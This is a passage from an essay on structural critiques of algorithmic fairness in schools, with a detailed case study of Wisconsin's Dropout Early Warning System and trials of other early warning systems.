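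A school could partly meet this objection by auditing what happens after the flag, comparing which students received tutoring and which graduated. Similarly, Selbst and colleagues accept that nobody can model a whole society, but suggest evaluating a technology together with at least one social element, such as the staff who use it.

They also doubt that any formula can capture fairness completely. In the United States, firing someone because of her race is illegal, but firing her for another reason may be legal. The outcome is the same, so a measure based only on outcomes cannot distinguish the two cases.

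In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) criticize parity measures for treating race as a fixed property of a person. They regard race as a position in a hierarchy that laws, censuses and other institutions have built. They describe group fairness as seeking "sameness across groups without regard for the difference between the groups".

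The equations are symmetrical, so if an analyst swaps the labels A and B, each criterion holds or fails exactly as before. A tool therefore gets the same result whether its extra false alarms fall on a group that schools have long mistreated or on the other group. A similar problem arose at the Ontario college, where two of the repairs favored whichever group was smallest.

Hanna and colleagues go too far when they add that group fairness treats everyone the same, since equalizing error rates usually requires a different threshold for each group. They still consider counts by race useful as description if researchers explain how they measured race and why.

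*Where fairness fails* (Hoffmann, 2019) traces the weaknesses of fairness research to American discrimination law. The legal scholar Alan David Freeman criticized the Supreme Court in 1978 for seeking blameworthy individuals and narrow chains of cause and effect, which put wider social conditions beyond the law's reach. Hoffmann thinks researchers make the same mistake when they look for a technical culprit, such as "bad data" or "bad algorithms".

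Hoffmann also criticizes considering race and sex separately, and assuming that justice is only about who gets rights, opportunities and money. Even if a tool gives false alarms to rich and poor people at the same rate, richer people are more likely to have the time and money to contest them. A school could reduce this inequality by making appeals easy. Hoffmann does not think these criticisms invalidate fairness research.

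### Six questions in order

None of these critics offers schools a checklist. Madaio and colleagues refuse to propose neat solutions because they think doing so would undermine their argument. The six questions below and their order are therefore reconstructed from the literature. They run from the decisions people make before a tool exists to its effects on the school.

The closest precedent is a five-point list by Selbst and colleagues. They want developers to ask whether technology suits the situation at all before considering its side effects, its definition of fairness, its fit with the local setting, and the people it involves. A district that hasn't bought anything yet would do well to begin the same way, with the last of the six questions, what the tool would displace.

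### Who defined the problem

A district that asks which students will drop out will get a list of students, but asking why three of its schools lose so many may instead reveal unfilled jobs in those schools. For *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) spent six months observing a corporate data science team as it turned business aims into prediction tasks. They found that these choices are rarely self-evident, and that a project's fairness often depends as much on them as on the finished model.

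Eynon and Gillani (2025), in *Computational Social Science and Critical Studies of Education and Technology*, criticize their own study on these grounds. With colleagues, they had collected more than 800,000 parent reviews of over 110,000 American schools. The language of the reviews was related to schools' average test scores but not to how much students learned from year to year. Because average scores are correlated with race and income, parents who rely on such reviews may reinforce existing gaps.

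The team had permission to use the reviews and was careful about what it claimed, and Eynon and Gillani think it followed several principles that fairness researchers would support. But it assumed that parents should choose among schools, which is a disputed policy. It also measured school quality by growth in test scores, partly because policy makers do. Eynon and Gillani still consider the findings valuable because they give people reason to doubt that ratings websites make school choice fairer.

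To learn who defined the problem, an assessor can read the contract and the minutes of the meetings that led to it, and talk to people who weren't invited to those meetings. The tool passes if the students and families it affects helped define the problem, and if the district also considered causes within its own control, such as staffing.

### What the label measures

Choosing a label turns a goal into a number. In an example from *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), a lender that wants to know about "creditworthiness" predicts the chance that a borrower will miss a payment. Coston and Kawakami's *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) examines such choices using the social science concept of validity, or whether a number measures what people take it to measure. One common test is whether the label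 predicts related outcomes. High school grades would probably pass, because students with good grades tend to do well in college.

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1930–2002) gave a reason to distrust this test. He argued that schools reward the manners, tastes and ways of speaking that children of educated parents learn at home, and treat them as signs of talent. Schools thereby pass class position from one generation to the next while appearing to reward merit. If high schools and colleges reward the same upbringing, high school grades will predict college grades, but the agreement may show only that both reward that upbringing.

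A better test would compare the label with independent evidence. In a writing course, for example, people who know nothing about the students could judge whether readers can follow the students' instructions or arguments. The label is sound if it agrees with that evidence and if students themselves would see the outcome as a loss. Leaving school without a diploma easily meets the second condition, but taking five years to graduate may not.

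### Which behavior and language count as normal

Michel Foucault described how modern institutions manage people by watching them, comparing them with a norm and correcting those who depart from it. He and later writers call this management biopolitics when it concerns people's bodies and health. Madaio and colleagues apply the concept to software that labels students' emotions and steers students toward states its designers consider good for learning. For an assessor, the concept is mainly a reason to ask who set the norm and what happens to students who don't meet it.

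Scholars in disability studies, which examines how societies create disadvantage for disabled people, make a similar point about buildings. Hoffmann gives the example of a building without wheelchair access, which keeps out many capable people because its designers assumed that everyone could climb stairs. Software designers make the same kind of assumption when they expect students to sit still and look at the screen.

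The norm may also concern who speaks in class. In an example Madaio and colleagues take from the writer bell hooks, white men in many college classes feel more comfortable volunteering, so instructors may call on them more often. Software that awarded points for participation would give these students higher scores because they are more comfortable speaking.

Jonathan Rosa and Nelson Flores, who study language and race, argue that people judge speech partly by who is speaking. Teachers may hear a Black or Latino student's English as deficient even when it follows the standard rules. Madaio and colleagues cite Rosa and Flores when discussing software that detects toxic messages on social media. Researchers found that this software rated messages in African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, as more toxic than messages in mainstream American English. A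 developer could equalize the error rates, but the software might still treat one variety as normal and the other as a problem. If Rosa and Flores are right, teaching students mainstream English would not fully solve this problem either.

A norm can be just even if some students find it harder to meet. Spelling tests apply a norm too, and many parents want their children to learn mainstream English because employers expect it. An assessor should read the scoring rules and the instructions given to the people who labeled the training data, then ask people who share the students' dialect or disability to review a sample of flagged cases. The tool passes if the school openly teaches the norm and can defend it as necessary, and if students can meet it in more than one way.

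### Whose data were used

Crenshaw's intersectionality bears most directly on how an assessor divides up the data. The courts that failed Black women did so partly because, as Hoffmann explains, they compared them with Black men or with white women, and an audit can repeat this error. Suppose a tool gives these false alarms to 400 students who will graduate:

| | Black students | White students | All |
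|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 20 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 30 of 200 |
| Men | 10 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 30 of 200 |
| All | 30 of 200 | 30 of 200 | 60 of 400 |

Audits by race and by sex each find a false-alarm rate of 15 percent for both groups, yet Black women get false alarms twice as often as Black men or white women do. Checking combinations of groups would reveal this, but Hoffmann argues that such checks alone do not make an assessment intersectional. Crenshaw was concerned with how institutions create categories and rank the people in them, so an assessor should also ask what happened in the school to make Black women's records look riskier.

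Data on group membership may be unreliable. Hanna and colleagues distinguish, among other things, the race a person ticks on a form, the race other people take her to be, and the race she thinks they see. If a teacher treats a student badly because of her race, the relevant measure is the race the teacher sees, but school records may contain only the race the student ticked. An audit based on the wrong measure can understate the problem. Even in the COMPAS dispute, a journalist who worked on ProPublica's analysis told Hanna and colleagues that he didn't know how the county had classified defendants by race.

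An assessor can also find problems in the data without comparing groups. Hanna and colleagues describe a review of police departments in 13 American jurisdictions that used software to predict crime. In nine of them, the software relied on data from periods when the department was under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. A school district could check its suspension records the same way, by comparing their dates with those of any civil rights investigation.

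Adding records from underrepresented students can make a model more accurate for them, but it also has drawbacks. Madaio and colleagues warn that data collection threatens the privacy of the groups historically most exposed to surveillance. Hoffmann argues that talk of inclusion can weaken opposition to structural inequality. Tang, London and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* that fixes aimed only at attributes such as race can create new structural injustice.

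The tool passes this part of the assessment if its training records come from schools like the one that will use it, and from a period when staff followed the rules. Families should also have known about the data collection and been able to object.

### What happens to a flagged student

Assessors can use Collins's matrix of domination to trace where penalties and benefits arise after a student is flagged. She describes power as working through institutions, through their rules and records, through ideas that make unequal power seem natural, and through everyday dealings between people. A flagged ninth-grader may attend a school that can't afford tutors, acquire a record that other staff can read, and come to think of himself as a likely dropout. His teacher may also stop calling on him. None of this affects the parity measures unless it changes whether he graduates.

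Staff can also respond to a tool differently over time. Selbst and colleagues note that a judge may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as an intrusion by a private company, and these reactions can shift as scores become familiar. They recommend pilot studies before full use. A school would look for evidence of these changes in a log of what staff did after each flag and in interviews with flagged students and their teachers.

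The tool does well if flagged students usually receive something they value and can easily correct an error. A district should also delete the flag when it is no longer needed, so that a poor ninth-grade year does not affect a decision in eleventh grade. If the log is mostly blank, the tool may be doing little harm, but it is not helping students.

### What the tool displaces

A school district that starts with software may never consider other solutions, a mistake Selbst and colleagues call the solutionism trap. They want researchers to compare a pretrial risk score with the decisions people already make and with policies that would make the score unnecessary, such as releasing everyone charged with a nonviolent crime.

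A school could do the same with the worked example. The imperfect tool misses 160 at-risk students in group A. A support program for everyone in A would reach them all, but it would need two and a half times as many places as the tool flags students in that group. In group B, where 100 students are at risk, a program for everyone would need ten places for each at-risk student, so targeting makes more sense there.

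A tool can also draw attention away from some of an institution's aims. Selbst and colleagues list seven reasons courts have for punishing people, including deterrence and rehabilitation, and warn that using dangerousness scores favors the one reason that software can put into numbers. A school that watches its predicted graduation rate may likewise pay less attention to how much students learn. A tool may also shift authority. When two otherwise similar hospitals introduced CT scanners, the machines became part of an existing struggle between radiologists and technicians over who could run them and interpret the results.

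The tool passes this step if the district compared it with a serious alternative that needed no software and had good reason to expect the tool to produce better results for the students with the most at stake. The money and staff time should not have come from counseling or teaching that those students already relied on. Budgets and staff schedules are the best evidence for this step.

### From an unjust setting to an unjust tool

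Madaio and colleagues make a strong case that American schooling is unjust and that its injustice affects the records developers use to build tools. But they sometimes conclude too quickly that the tools reproduce this injustice. For example, they write that algorithms trained on data from generations of racist policing will "inevitably" reproduce and worsen those practices, which doesn't follow from the history alone. Their own figures on school segregation come from an unjust school system's data too, yet they use those figures to criticize segregation.

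In a weak sense, a tool reproduces an injustice if the injustice is still there after the tool is used. Almost everything in a school meets this test, so it would not help a district choose between two tools. In a stronger sense, a tool reproduces an injustice if using it helps to keep the injustice going or adds to it. This claim depends on a further premise, that using the tool supports the rules, habits or divisions that produce the disadvantage. For instance, teachers might expect less of students the tool flags, or officials who can point to a successful audit might feel less pressure to staff the poorest schools.

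Hoffmann might reply that asking for a cause repeats the mistake that Freeman found in discrimination law. But the premise requires only that the tool contributes, not that there is a culprit or a single mechanism. The tool can contribute even if things would have gone no better without it. If counselors would have put the same students in the remedial track by hand, the software still contributes when it does the sorting, just as each of the two fires in the earlier example was a cause of the house burning down. Whether the district would gain by dropping the software is a separate question, which depends on what staff would do instead.

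Another approach is to ask whether a tool's evidence depends on injustice. In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) compare two imaginary policing tools. One uses past crime records to predict where crime will occur, and the other uses cameras spread evenly across a city to locate crimes that have just happened. Both operate in an unjust society and send more police to minority neighborhoods, but the first seems less fair.

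Loi and colleagues explain the difference by imagining a similar society without the relevant injustices. Camera footage would still be good evidence of where a crime took place there. Past crime records would mostly lose their value, because without segregation and disinvestment crime would probably not cluster in the same neighborhoods. Some places, such as busy train stations, are exceptions because crowds attract thieves in any society. If evidence fails this test, they advise more caution about using it to punish people, but they count the failure as an additional reason to use it to help people. If poor patients do badly on a drug because they can't get to appointments, a hospital should arrange transportation rather than refuse them the drug.

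The same test applies to schools. A student's home address probably predicts dropping out largely because of school funding and segregation, so it would fail the test. Missing thirty days of class would probably predict trouble even in a just society, though fewer students there might have to miss that many. A district that used addresses to keep students out of advanced courses would be penalizing them for an injustice they had suffered. If it used them to decide where to send tutors, the injustice would be a reason to use the tool, so an unjust setting does not by itself count against a tool.

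The test has limits. Nobody can observe a society without segregation, though Loi and colleagues reply that people need only reasonable confidence about what it would be like. The line between punishment and support is also unclear in schools, since a principal may see a remedial class as help while the student mainly notices that she has lost chemistry. And because the test examines only the evidence behind a flag, it can miss the effects of using flags for years. A district might send tutors to the same three schools every fall and, because the tutors are there, never replace the missing counselors. To detect this, an assessor would also need to know what the tool displaced.

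### Beyond the United States

Hoffmann, like Madaio and colleagues, focuses on the United States, and some of their arguments depend on American institutions. The racial categories in many American records come from a 1977 federal directive, which set out five groups, and its 1997 revision. Hanna and colleagues note that the meaning of race differs between countries, which makes international comparisons difficult. Someone who used the American categories in a French or Indian school could easily miss the divisions that matter most there.

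Selbst and colleagues describe light bulbs and generators that French engineers developed for West Africa. The equipment failed there because the engineers had not considered how rural villages might share a generator or how people paid for electricity. Selbst and colleagues conclude that software that is fair in one place may not be fair in another. Structural assessments have the same limit, so assessing a tool in Wisconsin doesn't show whether it suits schools in Kenya.

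The six questions probably apply in more countries than the answers do. Bourdieu developed his account of class in France, and it does not depend on American racial categories. Madaio and colleagues also point to research on AI in other parts of the world. In a 2021 study of India, Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues drew attention to caste and religion, and found that data there are often unreliable for social and economic reasons. They argued that merely adapting fairness measures to local groups could be superficial, because developers are so distant from the communities their models affect.

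Shakir Mohamed and colleagues wrote in 2020 about the legacy of colonialism in AI, including the testing of systems in poorer countries for the benefit of companies elsewhere. Their work is relevant to the question of who defined the problem, because a school system that imports its software may find that a company abroad defined it, using records from students who live under different rules and speak a different language.

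## Predicting which students will drop out

For about ten years, until October 2023, Wisconsin used its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) to estimate each middle school student's chance of finishing high school on time, and showed the results to schools. DEWS is a good case for trying the six questions because it is unusually well documented. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) compared the predictions for about 215,000 students with what later happened to them. They published the study again in 2025 at FAccT, a conference on fairness in computing. Journalists also interviewed some of the state's students, and the state explained publicly how it calculated the scores.

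### Why Wisconsin turned to prediction

American schools took up early warning systems in the 2000s. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 led them to collect far more data on students, and two 2007 studies, in Chicago and Philadelphia, showed that staff could spot likely dropouts from attendance, behavior and coursework. By 2014–15, 52 percent of the schools that answered a federal survey said they had some version of an early warning system.

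Wisconsin graduates about 90 percent of its students on time, one of the highest rates in the country, but in 2019–20 the rate was over 94 percent for white students and 75 percent for Black students. The news organization The Markup reports in *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) that the state's Department of Public Instruction first tried to address this gap in 2011 by requesting $20 million for a program called Every Child a Graduate, which would have sent resources directly to struggling districts. Governor Scott Walker instead cut nearly $800 million in state funding for public schools, and the program was dropped. The department began piloting DEWS in 2012.

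The department had at first seen the problem as struggling districts needing resources, but DEWS shifted the focus to finding students at risk of dropping out. The governor had already removed the $20 million, so scrapping the software would not have brought the program back. But the software let the state respond to the gap without giving extra money to the schools where it was widest.

### From school records to a red label

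DEWS used more than 40 facts about each student. Many described the student, including race, gender, disability, test scores, attendance, suspensions, changes of school, and whether the family's income was low enough for free or reduced-price lunch. Others described the student's year group, such as its size, its average test scores, and the share of its students who were poor or non-white. Every year the department trained a new model for each grade on the five most recent year groups whose graduation results it had. For example, the model for eighth graders in 2020–21 was trained on data from students who were in eighth grade from 2011–12 to 2015–16.

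The score ran from 0 to 1 and estimated a student's chance of graduating within four years of starting high school, so a low score meant a high risk. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction also calculated a margin of error, about 0.03 for most students, and set a threshold of 0.785. Its guide for schools, *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, gives the rule for turning scores into labels. A student was high risk if the score plus the margin was below the threshold, low risk if the score minus the margin was above it, and moderate risk otherwise. With a margin of 0.03, a score of 0.74 meant high risk, 0.77 moderate and 0.82 low.

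The department picked the threshold early on to keep a suitable number of students in each category, and schools could set their own.

Staff saw the labels as green, yellow or red on an online dashboard. High school counselors mainly used them to decide which incoming ninth graders to look at first. The state recommended starting with the high-risk students but did not require it. About two-thirds of districts opened the dashboard at least once a year between 2018 and 2021, though a district can log in without acting on the predictions. In The Markup's survey, 38 percent of the districts that replied said they used the predictions, but only 80 of more than 400 districts replied.

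### How well DEWS sorted students

Perdomo and colleagues looked at four year groups of eighth graders and found that the labels separated them clearly.

| Risk label | Share of students | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|
| Low | about 83% | nearly 97% |
| Moderate | about 6% | 83% |
| High | about 11% | under 70% |

They also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), a common measure of how well scores rank people. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen student who graduated on time had a better score than a randomly chosen student who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. DEWS had an AUC of 0.80, lower than its developer's earlier estimate of 0.86.

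The Markup described the same system as wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a student would not graduate on time. The two descriptions are compatible because high-risk students were about ten times as likely as low-risk students to miss on-time graduation, but most of them still graduated on time. The Markup counted every red label as a prediction of failure, although under the state's rule the label meant only that a student's chance of success was below 78.5 percent. A teacher who sees "high risk" in red next to a name could easily make the same mistake. The system also gave a green label to more than a third of the students who did not graduate on time, by the rounded figures in the table.

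The scores also underestimated students' chances of graduating on time. According to the department's guide, a score of 60 out of 100 meant that 60 percent of similar students in the past had graduated on time, but Perdomo and colleagues found that the actual rate was consistently higher than the score. They call this error benign because schools used the scores to rank students, and the ranking was sound overall. But the error would mislead a counselor who interpreted the scores as the guide described.

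### False alarms for Black students, priority for white students

The Markup reported in 2023 that the false-alarm rate of Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students, which suggests that DEWS too readily flagged Black students as likely to drop out. It also reported that the state had known since 2021 that the predictions were unfair.

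Perdomo and colleagues found a bias that seems to run in the opposite direction. Among students whose actual on-time graduation rate was 80 percent, white students had scores of around 0.35 and non-white students had scores closer to 0.6. A counselor who started with the lowest scores would therefore have reached the white students first, though both groups were at equal risk. The same pattern held across the range of scores. The counselor would also have reached students with disabilities and students from poor families after classmates at equal risk.

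An invented example shows how both findings can be true. In each of two groups of 1,000 students, some are struggling and have an 80 percent chance of graduating on time. The rest have a 98 percent chance, and DEWS labels them all green.

| | White students | Non-white students |
|---|---|---|
| Struggling students | 100 | 550 |
| Score of each struggling student | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Flagged as high risk | 100 | 550 |
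| Flagged students who graduate | 80 | 440 |
| All students who graduate | 962 | 881 |
| False-alarm rate | 8.3% | 49.9% |

The false-alarm rates differ by almost 42 points because many more of the non-white students are struggling. Yet a counselor who had time for 100 students and started with the lowest scores would see all 100 struggling white students and none of the 550 struggling non-white students, even though all 650 have the same chance of graduating.

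Rescaling the scores so that 0.8 meant an 80 percent chance in both groups would correct the order. It would not fix the false-alarm gap if schools kept flagging everyone at that level of risk, because the gap comes from the difference in base rates, as in Chouldechova's identity. The real data are messier than the example, partly because The Markup compared Black students with white students, while Perdomo and colleagues compared white students with all other students.

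Where schools offered tutoring, the ranking probably did more harm, because it sent tutors to white students first. But middle schools in Racine once used DEWS to choose students for the Violence Free Zone program, which included sending disruptive students to a separate classroom, so a false alarm could seriously harm a student. Perdomo and colleagues say it is unclear whether DEWS widened the state's racial gaps.

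### Whether a high-risk label helped

Comparing the graduation rates of flagged and unflagged students can't show whether the flag helped, because flagged students were already less likely to graduate. Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares students just below and just above a cut-off. A student whose score plus margin came to 0.784 got a high-risk label and one at 0.786 got a moderate one, but the two were otherwise nearly alike. If students just below the cut-off graduated more often than those just above it, the label, or the help that came with it, is the likely reason.

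The researchers took the 1,888 students within 0.01 of the threshold whose districts had opened the dashboard, fitted a straight line to the graduation rates on each side, and measured the gap between the lines at the threshold. Students labeled high-risk graduated an estimated 4.8 percentage points more often. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −2 to 11.6 points, so the data were also compatible with no effect. Moving from low to moderate risk went with a gain of 2.2 points, and that interval also included zero. The high-risk estimate rose to 5.7 points when the researchers halved the band around the threshold and fell to 2.4 when they doubled it.

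An effect of five points would be large, about the difference between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles for graduation, but the data are also compatible with no effect. The Markup's summary that DEWS made no difference for high-risk students therefore overstates the finding. The design covers only students near the threshold, and it compares one label with another, so it would miss any help that schools gave to students labeled yellow and red alike. A second test, of whether the predictions held any information about graduation beyond what was in the students' records, found no sign that the predictions had changed outcomes.

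Wisconsin may not have told schools what to do with the scores. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that introducing a prediction tool is a policy change whose results depend on the decisions people make afterwards. The state prescribed no action for any score and kept no record of the help students received. "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out,'" Sara Croney, superintendent of the Maple School District, told The Markup.

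### Finding schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed predictions about individuals, the question in their study most relevant to structural injustice. They trained two models on about 160,000 students and tested them on another 40,000. One model used all the available data. The other used only data about students' surroundings, such as their school's average math score and their district's income and spending per pupil, so it gave everyone in the same surroundings the same score. The researchers then picked out the 11 percent of students whom each model rated most at risk, to match the share DEWS flagged.

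The group chosen with individual data had an on-time graduation rate of 61 percent, compared with 68 percent for the group chosen from surroundings alone, so individual data helped only modestly. The published figures imply that the model without individual data had an AUC of about 0.80, the same as DEWS, though it used census and school finance data that DEWS lacked.

The researchers argue that the difference between 61 and 68 percent would not matter in practice. Suppose a program raises any student's chance of graduating by 5 points, unless the student is already almost certain to graduate. Each model picks about 4,400 students from the test group, so the program would produce about 220 more graduates with either model.

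This conclusion assumes that the program helps everyone by the same amount. If it prevented one failure in five, it would produce about 340 more graduates in the group chosen with individual data and about 280 in the group chosen with data on students' surroundings. But the program could also help the second group more, because its members had better attendance and test scores and so may have been closer to graduating and easier to help. Nobody has measured how the effect of help varies with risk in Wisconsin, so it isn't known which is right.

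Surroundings predict so well because Wisconsin's districts are heavily segregated by race and income. Even the model with individual data gave most students in the same school nearly the same chance of graduating. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools had graduation rates close to 70 percent, about the same as the rate for students DEWS labeled high risk. More than two-thirds of the students at these five schools were Black or Hispanic, and over 90 percent qualified for free or reduced-price lunch. The five schools accounted for 10 percent of the state's students who left without a diploma. Perdomo and colleagues conclude that Wisconsin's difficulty was finding something that would reliably help students, not identifying who needed help.

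Ten percent of the state's dropouts is a lot for five schools, but raising all five to the state average would cut the total by only roughly 7 percent. The researchers acknowledge the main drawback of targeting by place, which is that it misses struggling students in successful schools. The full model gave about a tenth of the students in their test less than a 90 percent chance of graduating, but the model without individual data did not flag them. The researchers expect these students to do better than others because their schools have more staff time to spare. That seems likely for some of them, but a poor student in a rich district may have trouble getting that time. The researchers also warn against applying the result to places with a different geography, such as New York City, though it may hold in Minnesota or Illinois.

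Students' surroundings predict whether they drop out, but this does not prove that changing a school would change its graduation rate, because a school's average test score also reflects who enrolls there. The study does not test a program aimed at schools. Still, its finding is a reason to doubt that a state like Wisconsin should buy a more accurate dropout risk score next.

### What the "at risk" label leaves out

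The dashboard gave each student a risk level for attendance, behavior, mobility and test results, four areas that the state considered open to change. All four describe the student. The calculation also included the student's school, but the dashboard did not list the school as something that could be changed. A counselor who opened a student's page would therefore see absences and moves, even if the school was the main reason for the low score.

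Under Wisconsin's mobility rule, a student who changed schools once in the previous year was a moderate risk, and one who changed more than once was a high risk. If Sandy, the mother in Young's example, had lost her home and moved her children to another school, they would have counted as moderate risks. Mia Townsend, a Black student from the Milwaukee area, wrote in The Markup that she changed schools often, partly because of unhealthy environments. When she was about 12, her parents took her out of a mostly white school because its staff did nothing about constant bullying. Under the rule, that move raised her risk rating but was not recorded anywhere as a problem with the school that had failed to protect her.

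Townsend and her classmate Maurice Newton learned about DEWS from a reporter during their junior year. Newton objected to the words "high risk" and wrote that the label "doesn't motivate them to graduate". Townsend thought the state should use its data to improve schools like those she had attended on Milwaukee's north side. Perdomo and colleagues recommend something similar. Kennise Perry, a former Milwaukee student, told The Markup that what matters is having people who give you a second chance, and said of the system, "you're already labeling them."

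These accounts are good evidence of how students feel about being scored, but weaker evidence that the label held students back, since Townsend and Newton did not know it existed. Any damage would have come through staff who saw the label and expected less of them. The regression discontinuity offers a partial check, because lower expectations should have reduced graduation among students just below the threshold. The overall estimate makes an average loss of more than 2 points unlikely. For non-white students, the interval ran from −7 to nearly 11 points, so the study can't rule out serious harm to the students most likely to get a red label.

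The label should also be compared with the decisions staff make without it. Townsend's counselor would not recommend her for Advanced Placement classes because her grades had slipped, a decision that required no software. She took two anyway, with encouragement from Newton and her parents, and enjoys them.

The state acknowledged that its schools are unjust. "It's math that reflects our systems," the department's spokesperson, Abigail Swetz, wrote to The Markup, adding that "the education system is systemically racist" and that the department needs tools like DEWS for that reason. In May 2023 the department told PBS Wisconsin that DEWS predicts the future from the past to change course in the present. Loi and colleagues similarly argue that evidence shaped by injustice can be an additional reason to help people. The argument is sound if flagged students get help, but after ten years the state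 could not show that they did.

### Why the state withdrew the scores

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction told district administrators in a letter that data from DEWS and a second system, which predicted readiness for college and careers, would no longer be available from October 12, 2023. The only reason it gave was to explore tools that "meet the current needs of school staff and the students they serve". The letter does not mention race, accuracy, or either of the studies. The department called the decision a pause and told schools to keep using local data to prevent dropouts. In August 2026 its web page still carried a notice that it was evaluating the future of both systems.

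The timing suggests that criticism played a part. The Markup published its investigation in April 2023. In September, García Mathewson reported in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* that the department's spokesperson said it had heard concerns for some time and was considering changes. She also reported a legal objection from Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. American governments may treat people differently by race only if this is narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. Woelfel's objection was that preventing dropouts is such a purpose, but it cannot justify using race in a system that may not prevent any. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union suggested using aggregate data where that is enough. The model based on surroundings would satisfy him in part, because it uses the racial make-up of year groups and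 districts but not the race of individual students.

### Trials of other warning systems

Randomized trials give stronger evidence on whether early warning systems work than DEWS, which researchers had to study after the fact. Faria, Sorensen and colleagues (2017), in *Getting students on track for graduation*, ran such a trial in 73 high schools in three Midwestern states, with 37,671 students in their first two years. In 37 of the schools, a dedicated team was supposed to follow a seven-step process for spotting and supporting students at risk.

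After a year, 10 percent of students in those schools were chronically absent, meaning they missed at least a tenth of their classes, compared with 14 percent in the other schools. In the same schools, 21 percent of students failed a course, compared with 26 percent in the others. Perdomo and colleagues mention only the fall in absence, which understates the trial's results. But the system had no effect on suspensions, or on the share of students with too few credits to graduate on time, which was 14 percent in both groups. Most schools carried out the seven steps poorly, and the trial ended too early to measure graduation.

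*An Efficacy Study of a Ninth-Grade Early Warning Indicator Intervention* (Mac Iver et al., 2019) tested a similar program, run by a half-time staff member placed in high schools, in a trial with 41 schools. Neither of the outcomes chosen in advance, attendance rates and credits earned, improved significantly, but chronic absence fell.

The largest trial took place in Guatemala, where nearly 40 percent of sixth graders leave before finishing ninth grade. Haimovich, Vazquez and Adelman (2021), in *Scalable Early Warning Systems for School Dropout Prevention*, randomly assigned 4,000 primary schools to four groups of 1,000. Staff in the first group got a half-day training and a short guide on how to keep students in school. The second group also got a list of the sixth graders whom a model rated most likely to drop out. The third got the training, the list and monthly reminders, and the fourth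 got nothing.

Dropout after sixth grade fell by 1.3 percentage points in the schools assigned to the program, at a cost of less than $3 a student. The effect was 1.5 points with training alone, 1.1 points with training and a list of students predicted to drop out, and 1.3 points with training, the list and reminders. These effects are too close to tell apart. The model could identify 82 percent of future dropouts, but the researchers detected no overall benefit from adding its predictions. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the training, which told teachers what to do.

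The list may still have made the help fairer. Principals in Guatemala thought boys were more likely to drop out, but girls were. Training alone reduced dropout among boys by 3.2 points and did not help girls. In schools that also received the list, boys and girls benefited about equally. Haimovich and colleagues call this suggestive. The result is an argument for individual prediction that structural critics should take seriously, because in this case the software seems to have corrected a prejudice in the people using it.

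CEEP's *Early Warning for Whom?* (2024), a brief from a research center at Indiana University, reports a less encouraging result. Yusuf Canbolat studied a warning system in a large urban district in the American Southeast, also with a regression discontinuity. The system cut chronic absence among better-off students by 1.3 percentage points, or 22 percent, but had no significant effect on disadvantaged students. The district was recovering from the pandemic and may not be typical. A parity audit of the flags would have missed this difference because it arose after students were flagged. A reminder or a phone call home can help a student who has lost the habit of attending, but does little for one who has no way to get to school.

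The strongest result comes from Liu and colleagues' six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, in which advising guided by student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. The program gave students advising, whereas Wisconsin let each school decide how to respond to a red label.

### When individual prediction is worth its cost

The Wisconsin study helped start a line of theoretical work on when governments should predict individual outcomes at all. In a 2024 paper, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt compared targeting individuals by predicted need with helping whole units, such as schools, on the same fixed budget. Abebe and Hardt also worked on the Wisconsin study, so the two papers are not wholly independent. In the 2024 model, targeting individuals works better only when inequality between units is low and the budget is high. If a few schools have most of the need, sending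 help there wastes little, and the state saves the cost of scoring every student.

*Who Pays the RENT?* (2025) disputes how general this is. It points out that the model counts outreach costs only for individual targeting, and assumes that officials already know who is best off and can leave them out. When both approaches include outreach costs, individual targeting reaches far more at-risk households wherever need is spread across many places. The disagreement is therefore largely about how need is distributed geographically, and it supports the caution Perdomo and colleagues give about New York.

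Other work weakens the case for precise predictions. *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* (2026) finds that very rough estimates of how much each unit would benefit are often enough to allocate help almost as well as possible. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) adds that when inequality is high, delaying help until predictions improve can do more harm than good. Wisconsin waited until middle school to score students, but a school's surroundings change slowly, so the state could have identified the schools that needed help when the children first enrolled. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026) notes that helping whole units also protects privacy because it requires less information about each person.

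A school district usually faces a more practical choice, between improving its predictions and serving more students. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, provide a way to compare the two. They measure a system by the share of the worst-off people it finds, and define a ratio:

prediction-access ratio = gain from serving more people / gain from better predictions

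If serving more people brings twice the gain of improving the predictions, it is the better choice as long as it costs less than twice as much. Suppose a system serves 20 percent of a population, aiming to reach the neediest 20 percent, and its predictions explain 25 percent of the variation in need. Under a formula that assumes need follows a bell curve, the system reaches about 44 percent of the neediest group. Raising the variation explained to 45 percent, a very large improvement, would increase that to about 54 percent. Serving 40 percent of the population with the old predictions would increase it to about 69 percent, a gain about 2.4 times as large.

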